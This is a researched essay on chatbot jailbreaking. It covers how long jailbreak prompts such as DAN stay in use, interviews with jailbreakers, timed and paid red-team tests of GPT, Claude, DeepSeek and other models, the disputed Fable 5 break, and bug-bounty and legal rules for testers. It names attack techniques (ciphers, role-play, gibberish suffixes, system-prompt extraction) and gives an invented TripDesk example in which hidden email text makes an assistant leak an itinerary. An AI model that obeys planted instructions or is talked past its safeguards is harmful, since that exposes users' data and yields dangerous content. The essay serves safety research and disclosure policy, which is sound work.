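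The safeguard thus stopped many specific wordings from working, but people kept using the ideas behind them. They reposted and adapted prompts in the DAN cluster for 276 days. A cluster built around a fictional "developer mode" lasted 280 days, the longest of the 11. These spans measure how long people stayed interested in a prompt, which could be longer than the prompt worked. Interest could even grow because an older wording had failed.

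Jailbreakers remember their prompts working for much less time. DAN stopped working for some users within days, and people interviewed in the winter of 2022–23 saw attacks stop working from one week to the next. Both accounts can be right, because OpenAI kept updating the ChatGPT website that winter, while Shen and colleagues tested fixed versions through the API. A company whose product used the March version might have remained exposed to jailbreaks that no longer worked on ChatGPT itself.

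Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of their data and left it unchanged. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Jailbreaks evidently changed, but slowly enough that most of the later ones still resembled the early ones. When they retrained the detector every week on its own classifications, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in a thousand.

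Part of this slowness comes from the simulation. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks in the data were repeated draws from the same 76 prompts, and the rule for novices kept selecting old, popular ones. The detector also did badly with kinds of attack that were new to it, catching only about one in eight of the prompts that used gibberish strings from Zou's automated method.

### The people who write jailbreaks

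For *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release and before GPT-4's. They began with the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. The interviews averaged nearly an hour and often included a live demonstration.

The interviewees included professors, software engineers, a penetration tester (someone companies pay to attack their computers), a game designer, an artist, a student and a person who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Eight had doctorates, and two had no education beyond high school. Some worked for Microsoft, Google or Robust Intelligence, the start-up that later helped to automate jailbreaking. The participants the researchers thank include Willison, who writes about prompt injection, and Greshake, who led the tests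 on Bing Chat.

Most of them did it in their own time because they were curious or enjoyed it. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Another described starting with an idle question and losing an hour or two to it. Metz found the same attitude that spring among enthusiasts who compared jailbreaking to a video game. Some of those interviewed had more serious reasons, such as showing the public that OpenAI did not have its technology under control.

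Attention and money also motivated participants. One participant's joke, a rap song that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of Chaucer, reached about 100,000 people. Another admitted he wanted to be hired for this work. A few already had such jobs, although formal red teams for language models barely existed yet.

The hobbyists usually spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, or up to a day if they planned to write about it, which helps explain how amateurs could act so quickly after a release. They also borrowed heavily from each other. One participant thought the scene consisted of perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter, who swapped ideas in group chats and built on them like improvising actors. Even a professional team that started with methods from academic papers went back to Twitter to assemble its tools.

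Few of the jailbreakers interviewed kept good records. One compared models in a spreadsheet, but most had scattered notes or relied on memory, and several thought they should be more organised. Nobody can therefore work out from their accounts how often attacks failed. One professional, asked whether any model could be made to misbehave, could not recall his team ever failing. Without a log of attempts, his memory is weak evidence that the team always succeeded.

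The participants' concerns often differed from those in newspaper coverage. Several worried less about a chatbot saying something offensive to the person who provoked it than about misinformation, automated hacking or attacks on products built with language models. One had shown the owners of a children's story website that it was vulnerable to prompt injection. When the owners tried the attack themselves, the site produced pictures of beheadings.

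One participant wondered whether prompt injection was already obsolete by the end of 2022, because its simplest form did not seem to work on Anthropic's model. Later flaws in ChatGPT and Copilot showed that it was not. Inie and colleagues observed that specific tricks tend to go out of date sooner than the broader strategies behind them, much as the DAN cluster outlived its early versions. By the time the journal version, *Summon a demon and bind it*, was published in 2025, many of the tricks demonstrated in the interviews no longer worked on the most popular models.

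Reading the models' answers can be unpleasant. Liu and colleagues warned their graders about the content, let them leave the study at any time and offered them counselling afterwards.

Inie and colleagues chose active and well-connected people, so their study shows that hobbyists and students worked alongside professionals but not in what proportions. The study may also underrepresent women, since they approached 12 people who were not men and only four agreed to take part.

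Shen's data cover more people in less detail. Of the 7,308 accounts that posted prompts, 803 posted at least one jailbreak, and 79% of those posted only one. Another 28 accounts posted jailbreaks over more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The busiest posted 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days and moved from targeting GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Shen and colleagues conclude that most people sharing jailbreaks were amateurs. That is likely, but an account does not reveal its owner's job, and a professional might also post just once.

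### Outside the public archives

The people interviewed by Inie and colleagues considered Twitter central to jailbreaking and shared much of their work there as screenshots. Shen and colleagues collected text from Reddit, Discord and websites. Their only Twitter material was part of a dataset of 50 prompts copied from images, none of which was a jailbreak. Their archive, the largest of jailbreak prompts, therefore largely missed Twitter, where some of the best-known finders were publishing.

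Private groups are harder still to study. Shen's team found its Discord servers through a public directory and looked only at the 20 largest that matched its search. Inie and colleagues learned of an invitation-only Slack group for professional red teamers from different employers, but none of the public collections include what its members told each other. The collections also lack the findings of testers who work for a developer under a secrecy agreement. Their best discoveries go into private reports, and the public may notice only that the model refuses slightly more often.

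Criminals have the strongest reasons to stay hidden. All the interviewees said they meant no harm, and Inie and colleagues acknowledge that people would be unlikely to admit to a crime. Shen and colleagues note that jailbreaks increasingly appear in underground services that misuse public chatbots. Someone who sells access to a working jailbreak would lose money by posting it on Reddit, so the archives probably overrepresent jailbreaks by people who wanted an audience.

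An unpublished jailbreak could well last longer than a published one, because the developer can't learn about it from a post. The Anarchy cluster, the closest thing to a test of this idea, gives it little support. Its posters kept it on Discord for more than three months, but people stopped sharing new versions after 159 days, sooner than in the average large cluster.

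## Timed and paid tests: how long it takes to break a chatbot

Few of the jailbreakers interviewed in the winter of 2022–23 kept records of their attempts, but several organisations have since run tests that measure how long a jailbreak takes or what it costs. Developers are particularly interested in these figures because they no longer promise to prevent every jailbreak. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, so the company tries to ensure that finding one takes "considerable time and effort".

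### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, attacks developers' models to test their safeguards. Its experts look for universal jailbreaks that produce forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. This standard is stricter than the one most of the 2023 experiments used.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two unnamed leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a public jailbreak to the earlier one. Breaking the later one took more than seven hours of expert work, and the team had to develop a new jailbreak. Both tests used requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects.

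This forty-fold difference is the best evidence that some safeguards have become harder to break, because the same institute tested both systems on the same subject. But it rests on one timing per system, and luck affects how long a search takes. If the two systems were equally hard to break, and an expert had the same small chance of success in every minute of work, the chance that one search would take at least *r* times as long as the other would be 2/(1 + *r*), or about 5% for *r* = 40. Luck is therefore a possible but unlikely explanation. The need for a new jailbreak makes it even less likely, since it suggests that the public ones no longer worked.

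In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's tests, Davies (2025) called time "a pretty rough metric". The team's attacks had become more sophisticated as defences improved, so the later system's attackers were probably more skilled. If so, the seven hours understate how much the safeguards had improved.

Davies also explained why social media and company reports seem to disagree about how easy jailbreaking is. The team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. A developer can therefore truthfully report strong safeguards in a system card while users are posting offensive answers on Twitter. The team also needed only about 30 minutes to jailbreak some developers' latest models, compared with about five hours for others.

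AISI attributes these differences mainly to how much work developers put into their safeguards. More capable models are not necessarily safer. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. Models with downloadable weights are especially hard to protect, because anyone running one can train away its refusals and leave out the classifiers.

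The institute's 2026 results concern cybersecurity. Its researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, The Decoder reports, and it worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI disclosed that AISI had also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, which came out in July, often within hours. Unlike ordinary attackers, the testers could read the reasoning of the system that monitors the model's answers, the exact wording of its policy, and its verdicts as they worked. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the reported jailbreaks, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

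These results don't show that GPT-5.6 took longer to break than GPT-5.5, though "within hours" is too vague to rule that out. Six hours is much longer than the 10 minutes Davies gave for harms outside biology. Developers may have since extended their stronger protection to cybersecurity, but Davies did not specify whether the 10-minute figure covered cyberattacks.

OpenAI also used software to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The search took more than 700,000 hours of processor time, or about 80 years on a single chip. With the safeguards running, the best jailbreak it found let the model complete 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the figure fell to zero. This is good evidence that OpenAI had blocked that jailbreak, but AISI's results show that people could still find others.

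### Anthropic's public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break its Constitutional Classifiers, two safety classifiers that check the user's message and the model's answer. Claude used a "constitution," a list of permitted and forbidden content, to write examples for training them.

An earlier version had already survived a two-month contest. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Nobody won the prize of up to $15,000. But that version refused too many harmless requests and cost a lot to run.

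Anthropic then reduced both problems and tested the new version on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. These worked 86% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38%, which could be due to chance, and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

The public challenge ran from 3 to 10 February and had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. It also says 339 people passed the first level, so its participant count may leave out anyone who failed there.

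Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did so on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had found a universal jailbreak. Another entrant's method was borderline because the entrant supplied parts of the last answer and reworked the prompt for some other questions. The remaining two got detailed answers to every question, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal.

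Anthropic had announced two prizes on the third day, $10,000 for the first entrant to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. It also rewarded the other two entrants, paying $55,000 in total. The most successful methods included ciphers, role-play and innocent code words, all of which jailbreakers had been using in 2023.

The 3,700 hours are the combined work of everyone who took part, about 11 hours each on average, and nearly all of them failed. The winning team may have needed only a tiny share of that total. AISI's seven hours are the work of experts who succeeded, so comparing the two figures can't show that Anthropic's system was 500 times harder to break.

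Some conditions made the challenge easier than a real attack. Entrants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try following the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal service it could have investigated users who repeatedly set them off. But a criminal would not have to stop after a week.

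### OpenAI's prizes and the problem of no winner

OpenAI has offered rewards for universal jailbreaks in biology since July 2025. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) announced the first contest, which covered ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks for its user.

OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that could get GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. The prompt had to work in a new conversation without triggering moderation. The first team to get all ten answers using several prompts would receive $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) scheduled testing to start on 16 September, 40 days after the model's release. The contest therefore could not measure how long the first jailbreak took, and two start-ups had already published attacks on GPT-5 within about a day of its launch.

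The top prize was still $25,000 in April 2026, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had only five questions and covered the model only in Codex Desktop, an app for programmers. In July OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and made the contest a permanent private programme. Applicants need the company's approval and must sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement whether anyone had won an earlier prize. It might have raised the reward because nobody had won, or because a winner had shown that such reports were worth paying for.

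Even if nobody has won, that would be weak evidence that the models are safe. Suppose the entrants in a contest find universal jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of λ per hour of combined work. The chance that they find none in *T* hours is

*P*(none) = *e*^(−λ*T*)

Anthropic's public challenge produced one clear universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours of work. At that rate, a contest with 3,000 hours of work would end without a winner about 44% of the time. Anthropic's earlier contest involved about that much work, so its lack of a winner doesn't show that the earlier version was stronger. The comparison is rough, because the rate comes from a single success and the earlier contest had ten questions instead of eight. But even if entrants found one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours on average, or about every two days with a crowd like the public challenge's, they would still have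 a 5% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours.

The calculation can't be done for OpenAI's contests without knowing how many people took part and for how long. The contests also exclude many of the people who matter, because criminals are unlikely to apply under their own names and hand over a working jailbreak, and some researchers will not accept a ban on publishing. An expert who gets four of the five questions answered doesn't win the main prize, though OpenAI may pay a smaller award.

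A test's length can also make a large difference to its result. If Anthropic had closed its public challenge after five days, it could have announced that nobody had passed all eight levels. Other testers may also succeed where prize-hunters fail. Anthropic worked with AISI and CAISI, a similar centre in the US government, and reports that their software turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

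### Old jailbreaks and cheap attacks in 2026

FAR.AI, the non-profit group that removed GPT-4's safeguards through fine-tuning in 2023, has published two sets of tests in 2026. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. The model refused every harmful request when the researchers asked plainly. The three jailbreaks they then tried succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every subject, including weapons and cyberattacks.

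The fastest attack took about 15 minutes and succeeded every time. Somebody had posted it on social media for DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, and it worked unchanged on V4-Pro. The other two attacks took about 45 and 150 minutes and each succeeded 99.6% of the time. The extra work didn't raise the success rate, but it showed that DeepSeek would have to fix more than one weakness.

Struppek and colleagues conclude that low-skill attackers could break the model. This is convincing for the public jailbreak, because an attacker only has to copy it. The other timings come from professional testers, so a beginner might need longer. DeepSeek could add filters to its own service, but it can't change copies people have already downloaded.

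Some models may help with certain harmful tasks without a jailbreak. AISI and CAISI tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that its safeguards allowed it to help develop software attacks, according to NIST, the US standards agency. K3 was much worse at this work than the leading American models, so it was not the most dangerous model despite its weak safeguards.

FAR.AI's other project measures how much it costs to find a jailbreak, rather than how many hours it takes. The group built software that combines known jailbreak techniques in many ways and ran the same attacks on four models. It called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

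*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a cost of $58 to break xAI's Grok 4.5 in every subject and $24 to break it in cybersecurity alone. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 to break. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, and estimated that an attacker would probably need to spend more than $14,000 to find one this way.

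AISI, however, found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round. Its experts could see inside the safeguards and invent new attacks, while FAR.AI's software recombined known ones. OpenAI had also worked on blocking AISI's jailbreaks before the model's release. FAR.AI warns that its result does not certify the model as safe and that a skilled attacker could probably do better than its software. FAR.AI's cost figures are most useful for comparing models, because it used the same attacks on every model.

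### Did anyone jailbreak Claude Fable 5 in June 2026?

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Within days Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, announced on X that they had "liberated" it. The evidence was screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what Pliny presented as the model's system prompt. On 12 June, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, despite thousands of hours of red teaming.

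Anthropic denied that Pliny had demonstrated a jailbreak. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of the examples. Fable 5 passes requests that touch on sensitive subjects to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a user could mistake the older model's answer for Fable 5's. Outsiders can't check this explanation without Anthropic's logs.

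Anthropic argued that the remaining examples contained only general information available in public sources. Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models. The classifiers that guard against the worst dangers run separately, and Anthropic found no sign in recent usage that anyone had bypassed them to obtain truly dangerous content. Anthropic also explained after the dispute that it publishes its system prompts and does not try to keep them secret, so obtaining one does not break a safeguard.

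Pliny and Anthropic could both be right, because they used different thresholds for what counts as a break. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) separates narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks from minor ones, which only get answers that the classifiers block mostly as a precaution. On 30 June Anthropic considered every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 to be minor and knew of no universal one. Pliny probably still broke the model within days, if getting any answer that the safeguards should have blocked counts as a break.

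Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon, but three weeks after the launch it was also calling minor cases jailbreaks. In the February 2025 challenge, the grader checked whether an answer contained enough of the detail that a model without safeguards would give. It did not check whether the information was already public.

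The lack of a universal jailbreak by 30 June is also limited evidence that Fable 5 is hard to break, because the public could use it for only about three days before Anthropic withdrew it on 12 June to comply with a government order. The thousands of hours of testing before the launch are stronger evidence.

The bug bounty company 0DIN tried its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks on Fable 5 on the first day. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 worked, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The trend is consistent with Anthropic's claim that its safeguards had improved, but it probably exaggerates the improvement, because the withdrawal cut 0DIN's testing short and the catalogue consisted of jailbreaks that had worked on older models, as did the one Albert tried on GPT-4.

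### Has the time grown since GPT-4?

No organisation has repeated one test on every major model since March 2023, so a single trend line from GPT-4 to the present would be misleading. In AISI's biology tests, the time needed to break some well-defended systems rose from minutes to hours. In cybersecurity, AISI's experts still needed only hours to break OpenAI's 2026 models. FAR.AI broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro in about 15 minutes with an old public jailbreak, which is faster than any time Adversa AI gave for GPT-4, even though FAR.AI used a stricter standard. The evidence that the gap between models has widened is therefore clearer than the evidence that a typical model takes longer to break.

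Table rows that share a letter are comparable. Comparison B is approximate, because OpenAI gave no exact time for GPT-5.6 and the testers' access may have differed.

| Model | Date | Finder | Time or cost | Threshold | Source | Compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Adversa AI | One hour to "few hours" after release | A few harmful answers | The firm's posts | None |
| Unnamed earlier system | 2024–25 | AISI | 10 minutes of expert work | Universal, biology | UK AI Security Institute | A |
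| Unnamed later system | Six months later | AISI | More than seven hours of expert work | Universal, biology | UK AI Security Institute | A |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers | February 2025 | 339 participants | About 3,700 hours combined | One method for eight chemical weapons questions | Anthropic | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | AISI | Six hours | Universal, cybersecurity | The Decoder | B |
| GPT-5.6 | By July 2026 | AISI | Often "within hours" | Universal, cybersecurity | OpenAI | B |
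| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | May 2026 | FAR.AI | 15, 45 and 150 minutes | At least 98% of requests in each subject | Struppek and colleagues | None |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Pliny the Liberator | Within days of release | Some restricted answers, disputed | SecurityWeek | None |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Several testing teams | No success in thousands of hours | Universal, cybersecurity | Anthropic | None |
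| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | FAR.AI | $58 | More than 75% of requests in a subject | *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | C |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | July 2026 | FAR.AI | Less than $300 | More than 75% of requests in a subject | *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | C |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | FAR.AI | No success, estimated at more than $14,000 | More than 75% of requests in a subject | *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | C |

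## Company rules and the law: what outsiders may test, report and be paid for

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for universal jailbreaks only if the finder has applied to a private programme and signed a non-disclosure agreement. Their public bug bounties exclude jailbreaks, and OpenAI's has done so since it opened in April 2023, four weeks after GPT-4's release. Most jailbreakers therefore work without pay, and often without clear permission.

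### OpenAI's bounties from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's first bug bounty, run through the platform Bugcrowd, paid $200 to $20,000 depending on severity, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023). Researchers could earn money for breaking into a customer's account, but not for getting GPT-4 to explain how to make a weapon. OpenAI excluded model safety issues because, according to its rules, they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often require substantial research.

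A 2024 copy of OpenAI's rules lists the DAN jailbreak as an example of what not to report. The rules also exclude cases where the model only pretends to run code or reveal secrets. OpenAI printed the warning "STOP. READ THIS. DO NOT SKIM OVER IT." above and below these exclusions, probably because people had been sending such reports anyway.

OpenAI asked people to report jailbreaks through a separate web form and did not pay them, but it did extend its safe harbor to them. A safe harbor is a promise not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith and within stated rules, though many companies promise only not to sue. OpenAI's rules also required finders to keep the details confidential until the company agreed to their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. Someone who immediately posted a jailbreak on Twitter would probably have lost the protection.

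The reason for the exclusion fits most jailbreaks, but prompt injection less well. OpenAI could not guarantee that ChatGPT would never obey a planted instruction, but it could make a discrete fix, such as stopping the app from loading images from an attacker's server. The rules allowed for such cases by accepting model problems that had a directly verifiable effect on the security of a service. In practice the boundary was hard to apply, and in 2024 OpenAI closed Rehberger's first report of false memories as a safety issue rather than a security one.

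On 25 March 2026 OpenAI opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty for abuse that does not meet the usual definition of a security flaw. The program accepts reports of attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a victim's AI agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026).

This threshold saves OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but it is a poor measure of danger. If an attacker emails a planted instruction to 1,000 people and it works one time in ten, the attacker gets data from about 100 of them. Yet the same attack, reported by a researcher, would fall well short of the threshold.

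The programme also covers ways of evading account bans, and answers that reveal proprietary information about how OpenAI's models reason. These categories protect the company at least as much as its users.

OpenAI still treats jailbreaks as out of scope. Its examples are a model that uses rude language or returns information that is easy to find with a search engine, but the exclusion is wider than that. The company may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* quotes OpenAI as saying that it "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". OpenAI has widened the list of harms it pays for but kept its 2023 principle of paying only for problems it can fix. Finders may attack only their own test accounts.

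### What other developers pay for

Google set similar limits as early as October 2023, when it excluded harmful answers that were already available online and anything an attacker could already do with other tools (Google, 2023). Two years later it opened a dedicated AI programme that excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google argued that a bounty was the wrong format for problems with content and asked people to report them through its products instead.

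The same programme does cover attacks that leak private data or change a victim's account. A planted email that made Gemini, Google's chatbot, forward someone's documents might therefore qualify, even though prompt injection by itself does not. Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of attacks that change a victim's account in flagship products such as Search and Gemini, and up to $15,000 for those in less prominent products. Bonuses can raise the top reward to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

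Google paid more than $430,000 for AI flaws in about two years. SecurityWeek reports that Google paid $12 million across all its bounties in 2024, so AI flaws accounted for about 2% of the annual total. That could mean that Google's AI products had few serious flaws, but bounty rules that exclude the most common kinds of attack would also keep the total low.

Microsoft pays between $250 and $30,000 for flaws in the consumer version of Copilot. Its *Copilot Bounty Program* excludes leaks of the system prompt and prompt injections that affect only the person typing them, which rules out most jailbreaks. The program pays more for older kinds of flaw. A critical code injection earns up to $30,000, while "inference manipulation", one of the few categories specific to AI, earns at most $8,000. Microsoft may also decline to pay for a type of flaw if it is already working on a broad remedy, which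 a finder cannot know in advance.

Anthropic has several channels for reporting flaws, and researchers have to choose the right one. Its public bounty, as revised in May 2026, covers infrastructure and code and directs jailbreak reports to an email address. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for universal jailbreaks about biological threats. The maximum was $15,000 in the 2024 round and $25,000 in the round described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. People outside the current programme can report such jailbreaks through the *Public Vulnerability Reporting* form. Anthropic also opened a HackerOne channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, but in its announcement it promises only to review reports and doesn't mention a reward.

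In the table, a dash means that the programme's published terms or the coverage of its launch do not specify the point.

| Programme | What it covers | Top reward | When the finder may publish | Safe harbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security bounty | Software flaws | $20,000 in 2023, later raised fivefold | When OpenAI agrees, with a target of 90 days | Yes, including research on models |
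| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Prompt injection against agents and other abuse | — | — | — |
| Anthropic, public bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code | — | After written confirmation from Anthropic | Yes, if Anthropic judges that the finder acted in good faith |
| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks, biology | $35,000 | Only with consent, even after a fix | — |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 channel | Cybersecurity jailbreaks | — | — | — |
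| Google, AI programme | Data theft, account changes and similar harm | $30,000 with bonuses | — | — |
| Microsoft, Copilot bounty | Security flaws that affect other users | $30,000 | General account after the fix, attack details 30 days later | Yes, for good-faith research within the rules |

The rules on publication give developers more control than software security's 90-day custom does. Under Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, updated on 20 November 2026, a finder who sets a deadline for the fix forfeits the reward. Project Zero sets a deadline in every report, so a researcher who followed its practice could not collect Microsoft's bounty.

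Microsoft also requires finders to withhold the details of an attack for 30 days after the fix. Project Zero had abandoned its own 30-day wait a week earlier. Such a wait protects Copilot customers less than it would protect Windows users, because Copilot customers seldom have an update to install.

In its public bounty, Anthropic supports finders' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation, with no limit on how long that may take. It also promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. Its private programme is much stricter. Participants may say that they took part, but they may not describe a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has blocked it. When Anthropic pays for a jailbreak that stays secret, other developers and researchers cannot learn from it.

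### Testing without permission

The most likely penalty for testing a chatbot without permission is a ban. A chatbot's terms of service usually forbid users to get around its safeguards, so the developer can close a jailbreaker's account without going to court. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening such bans. A researcher who loses an account halfway through a study cannot finish it or repeat the earlier tests.

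Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, point to terms that forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". A broad reading of "automatic data collection" could cover a script that sends a chatbot the same question 200 times to measure how often it refuses. Such terms could therefore deter careful experimenters more than hobbyists who take one screenshot.

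A tester may also worry about prosecution. The main American law on computer misuse, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the authorisation one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not exceeded his authorisation when he searched a licence-plate database in return for money, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his employer forbade using it for that purpose.

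By the same reasoning, someone with a valid account who types a jailbreak into a chatbot probably runs little risk under this law. The risk is greater for someone who reads other people's data, as any visitor to DeepSeek's open database could have done. It is also greater for someone who opens a new account after a ban, because the company has clearly withdrawn its permission.

The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would stop bringing charges under the Act for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. The policy helps finders, but a later administration could withdraw it, and companies can still sue. It is unclear whether "security research" includes, for example, testing whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women. Cohen and Sherrets write that HackerOne has urged the department to extend the policy to good-faith AI research.

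Copyright law adds another uncertainty. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. It is unsettled whether a chatbot's safeguards count as such a measure. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and an existing one protects good-faith security research.

Supporters of AI research asked for a further exemption to cover tests for bias and other harmful behaviour, but the Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024 on the Copyright Office's advice. The Office concluded that companies' control of their platforms, not section 1201, caused the obstacles researchers had described, so an exemption would not remove them.

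The refusal left testers without the certainty they had asked for, though it did not make jailbreaking illegal. If, as the Office reasoned, the main obstacle is a company's power to close accounts, the most useful protection is a promise from that company.

### The safe harbor proposal of 2024

Longpre and colleagues had asked developers for such a promise in a March 2024 paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. The paper asked for a legal safe harbor, which would protect good-faith testers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect their accounts. More than 100 researchers signed an accompanying open letter.

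The technical part is harder to deliver because a researcher testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent sends the same messages as a terrorist who wants to make one. The developer's monitoring system ought to flag both. The paper suggested that universities or non-profits could vet researchers, so that companies would not choose their own critics. It also called for an appeals process for people whose accounts a company had suspended.

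The public bounties give finders only partial protection. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against a finder who follows its policy, but this safe harbor does not mention account bans. The company also decides "in our sole determination" whether the finder acted in good faith, even when the report embarrasses it.

### The three measures of 2025

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, the 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues, widened the campaign from protecting testers to the whole process of reporting flaws. Its 34 authors recommend a standard report with rules for testers, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection, and better ways to share reports among developers.

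The proposal has some support inside the industry, since its authors include people affiliated with Google and Microsoft as well as with universities and non-profits. Some of the affiliations are also a reason for caution, because Longpre and Appel's summary of the paper recommends reporting platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, and people from both companies co-wrote the paper.

The standard report is meant to give a developer enough information to reproduce a flaw and decide how urgent it is. Longpre and colleagues found the form hard to design because the relevant questions change if the flaw has already harmed somebody or an attacker is using it. The example below follows their proposed fields and describes a flaw in an invented product, TripDesk, an assistant that reads its users' email and books their travel.

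| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | TripDesk 2.1, web version, default settings |
| Dates | Found 3 September, last reproduced 5 September |
| Description | Hidden text in a hotel's email makes the assistant send the user's itinerary to a stranger |
| How to reproduce | Send the attached email to a test account, then ask for a summary of tomorrow's bookings |
| Frequency | 12 of 20 attempts, and none of 20 with the hidden text removed |
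| Policy violated | The developer's rule against sharing personal data without consent |
| Known harm | None, and no sign that attackers are using it |
| Tags | Privacy, prompt injection, also works on one rival product |

The frequency row is the main difference from a conventional bug report. The 20 attempts without the hidden text show that the text caused the leak. OpenAI's bounty requires an attack to work at least half the time. The finder cannot yet be confident that this one does, because 12 successes in 20 attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%. At the same success rate, the finder would need about 100 attempts for the whole interval to lie above 50%. That is easy with a script, if the terms of service allow scripts.

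The report comes with rules of engagement that specify what a tester may do. Longpre and Appel want companies to take legal action only if there is evidence that a tester broke these rules. This would shift the burden of proof away from the finder, who has to satisfy the company under a policy like Anthropic's.

Under the second measure, developers would accept reports on safety and trustworthiness as well as security. Finders could report anonymously and stay in contact while the developer reproduced the flaw and worked on it. According to Longpre and Appel, many companies offer only an email address, which does not support this process.

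The paper's third measure is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports and pass them to everyone affected. In the TripDesk example, these would include the company that trained the underlying model, the rival whose product has the same flaw, and other businesses that use the model. The finder may not know who these businesses are, because companies often build a model into their products without saying so. The centre would decide how long to keep a sensitive flaw private, consider requests for more time, and eventually inform the public.

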